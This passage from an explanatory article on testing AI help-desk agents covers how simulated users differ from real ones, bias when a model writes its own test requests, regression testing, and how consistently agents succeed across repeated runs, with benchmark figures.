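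Most general-purpose simulators made the task easier for the agent than people did. They tended to give all the details at once, stay polite and tolerate the agent's mistakes. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. But the agent did worse with the four models trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

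One of the four was UserLM-8b, the model whose messages an AI-text detector rated nearly as human as real ones. It still included 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Text can therefore read like a person's and still give more information than a person would.

Instructions to behave more like people didn't solve the problem. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The human customers in the study also had written instructions with the details of their task. Real users, such as an employee with a broken VPN, don't have these, so the gap between simulated and real users may be even larger in practice.

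Human raters noticed something similar in Li, Luo and colleagues' *ATBench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 synthetic records of agents at work. Three people rated 50 records each for realism. The average was 4.09 out of 5, and the users' requests scored lower than the tool definitions. The researchers suggest this is because generated users put their whole background and every constraint into one message, while real users write less or spread it over several turns. The ratings are weak evidence for this, since the averages for the four aspects were all between 4.02 and 4.15, but the explanation fits what Zhou and colleagues measured directly.

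A naturalness judge that reads one request at a time will miss most of these differences. Request B about the VPN deserves its 5, but an employee might well write "vpn down again" and give the email address and deadline only when the agent asks. The score also can't reflect how often people need each tool. Every request in a set could score 5 even if all of them were complete, single-message requests and half were for tools that hardly anyone uses.

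Before launch, the tester can ask employees to describe recent problems in their own words. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 such questions. For the help desk, the tester could use them to set rough weights for the tools and see how often people leave out a required value, then add cases in which the agent has to ask for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest first using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the ranking changes, the tester should rely on the one from the tests with people.

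### Requests written by a model from the agent's family

A generated test may favour the model that wrote it and related models, which might also treat "ASAP" as priority 4. This can happen even when a program grades the agent, so it is a separate problem from a judge that gives higher scores to text from its own model family.

It is hard to say how large this effect is for tool calls. When Claude reworded the questions in the study of geographic search systems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored well on them, but it may simply have been a better system. A tester can separate the two explanations by using two models both as writers and as agents. Suppose the pass rates are:

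| | Requests written by model A | Requests written by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running on model A | 92% | 89% |
| Agent running on model B | 88% | 91% |

Model A leads by 4 points on its own requests and trails by 2 points on Model B's. Averaged over both sets, it leads by 1 point, and each model gains about 3 points from having written the requests. Both models should write from the same reference calls, and both sets should go through the same filter. Otherwise, one set may be easier than the other.

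If the budget allows only one writer model, it should come from a different model family than all of the agents. Reference calls need as much care as the wording of requests. For example, checking whether requests sound natural would not reveal the problem with Llama-3.1-8B's double role in *SynAE*.

### What generated tests are good for

Generated tests are still useful, partly because they cover needs that rarely appear in real requests. A need that makes up 0.5% of requests has a 61% chance of not appearing in 100 real messages. If that need is deleting an employee's account, the company will want to test it anyway. Kucia and Gawlik recommend using generated questions to check that a system can handle the whole collection. Real data may also contain private information that a company can't put in a test.

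Generated tests also work well for comparing two versions of one agent. Bad cases that both versions fail lower both scores equally, so they don't affect the difference. Suppose a new version of the help-desk agent passes 30 cases that the old one failed and fails 12 that the old one passed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the new version is probably better on this test, whatever the true pass rates are.

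The company should read those 42 cases before switching. Some of the 30 gains may come from faulty cases, for example if the new version happens to map "fairly urgent" to priority 3. The 12 losses deserve even more attention, because if most of them involve create_ticket, which accounts for 60% of real requests, the new version could be worse for employees despite its higher score.

Regression checks should use the same cases for every version of the agent. If the cases were regenerated each time, a change in score could come from either the agent or the test. But once developers have repeatedly adjusted the agent to pass a fixed set, its score on that set will be misleadingly high, so it helps to keep a second set that they don't see.

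### One correct call is not reliability

A single run also can't show whether an agent would succeed again. If an agent has a 95% chance of handling a request correctly and each run is independent, the chance that it succeeds 20 times in a row is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. An employee who files 20 tickets a year with this agent will probably have at least one go wrong.

Two agents with the same average score can fail in very different ways. One might have a 95% chance of success on every request, while another might always succeed on 95% of requests and always fail on the rest. Both would score about 95% if each test case ran once. With 20 runs per case, the first would pass every run on about 36% of the cases and the second on about 95%. The second agent is easier to manage because a company can find the requests the agent can't handle and send them to a person.

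Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found a difference of this kind between leading models. They ran agents on 507 business tasks, 20 times each, in ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft. The tasks come from retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Every run starts with a fresh copy of the records. A simulated user makes the same opening request each time and gives more details only when the agent asks. A program then checks the final database, so the agent can take any route to the right result but fails if it changes a wrong or extra record. For 30 of the tasks, the agent's final message must also meet certain requirements.

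| Model | Average over all runs | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks in every run and 45 in none, according to Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*. On the other 334, about two thirds of the total, its result varied from run to run. The number of tasks that Claude Opus 5 passed in every run was nearly twice as high, but the two models would look almost the same in a test with one run per task.

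Retries can hide inconsistent results. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.4% of the tasks in at least one of 20 runs, but only 10.9% in all 20. A high rate of passing at least once is useful if someone can check each attempt and discard the failures. It is of little use at a help desk, where a failed first attempt may already have changed the wrong ticket.

Checking the database matters because both the agent and the user can be wrong about what happened. In an example from Microsoft, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room and the agent confirms the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out on arrival. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people rated 33% of the conversations that passed the automatic database check as unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 71% of those that failed it as successful. Some of these disagreements probably arose because the checks were faulty,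 and others because the raters couldn't see the records.

Many of the failures in ThinkingBox would not occur in a single-call test. On average, in 79.9% of a model's failed runs, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search (96.4% for Claude Opus 5). A test that ends after the first call to create_ticket can't show whether the agent will notice that the service rejected the call. Li and colleagues sorted the failures by what appeared in the records, so these figures don't establish what caused each failure.

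The numbers also don't directly predict how reliable a simple help-desk tool would be. Tasks took 4 to 9 actions on average, depending on the field, and the agents had to follow policies of up to 3,684 words. An agent should be much more consistent when it only has to open a ticket. Some of the variation may come from the simulated user, whose answers can change between runs. That user is also cooperative, so the agents could be less reliable with real customers than they are in the table.

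Variation between runs can also come from the grading. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, where a language model writes new grading criteria for each run and then applies them. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, which is about the variation expected if every task had the same 69% chance of passing on each run. Grading the same records several times would show how much of the variation comes from the grading. An IBM-style test compares the agent's calls with fixed reference calls, so variation between repeated runs would come mainly from the agent.

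Princeton University's agent leaderboard has stopped adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability, according to its *TAU-bench Airline* page. For the help desk, the tester could run each case five times and report both the average pass rate and the share of cases that passed every time. Important requests need more runs, because even 20 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%. These runs should use many different wordings, because an agent that always handles request B correctly may still fail when an employee writes "vpn down again".
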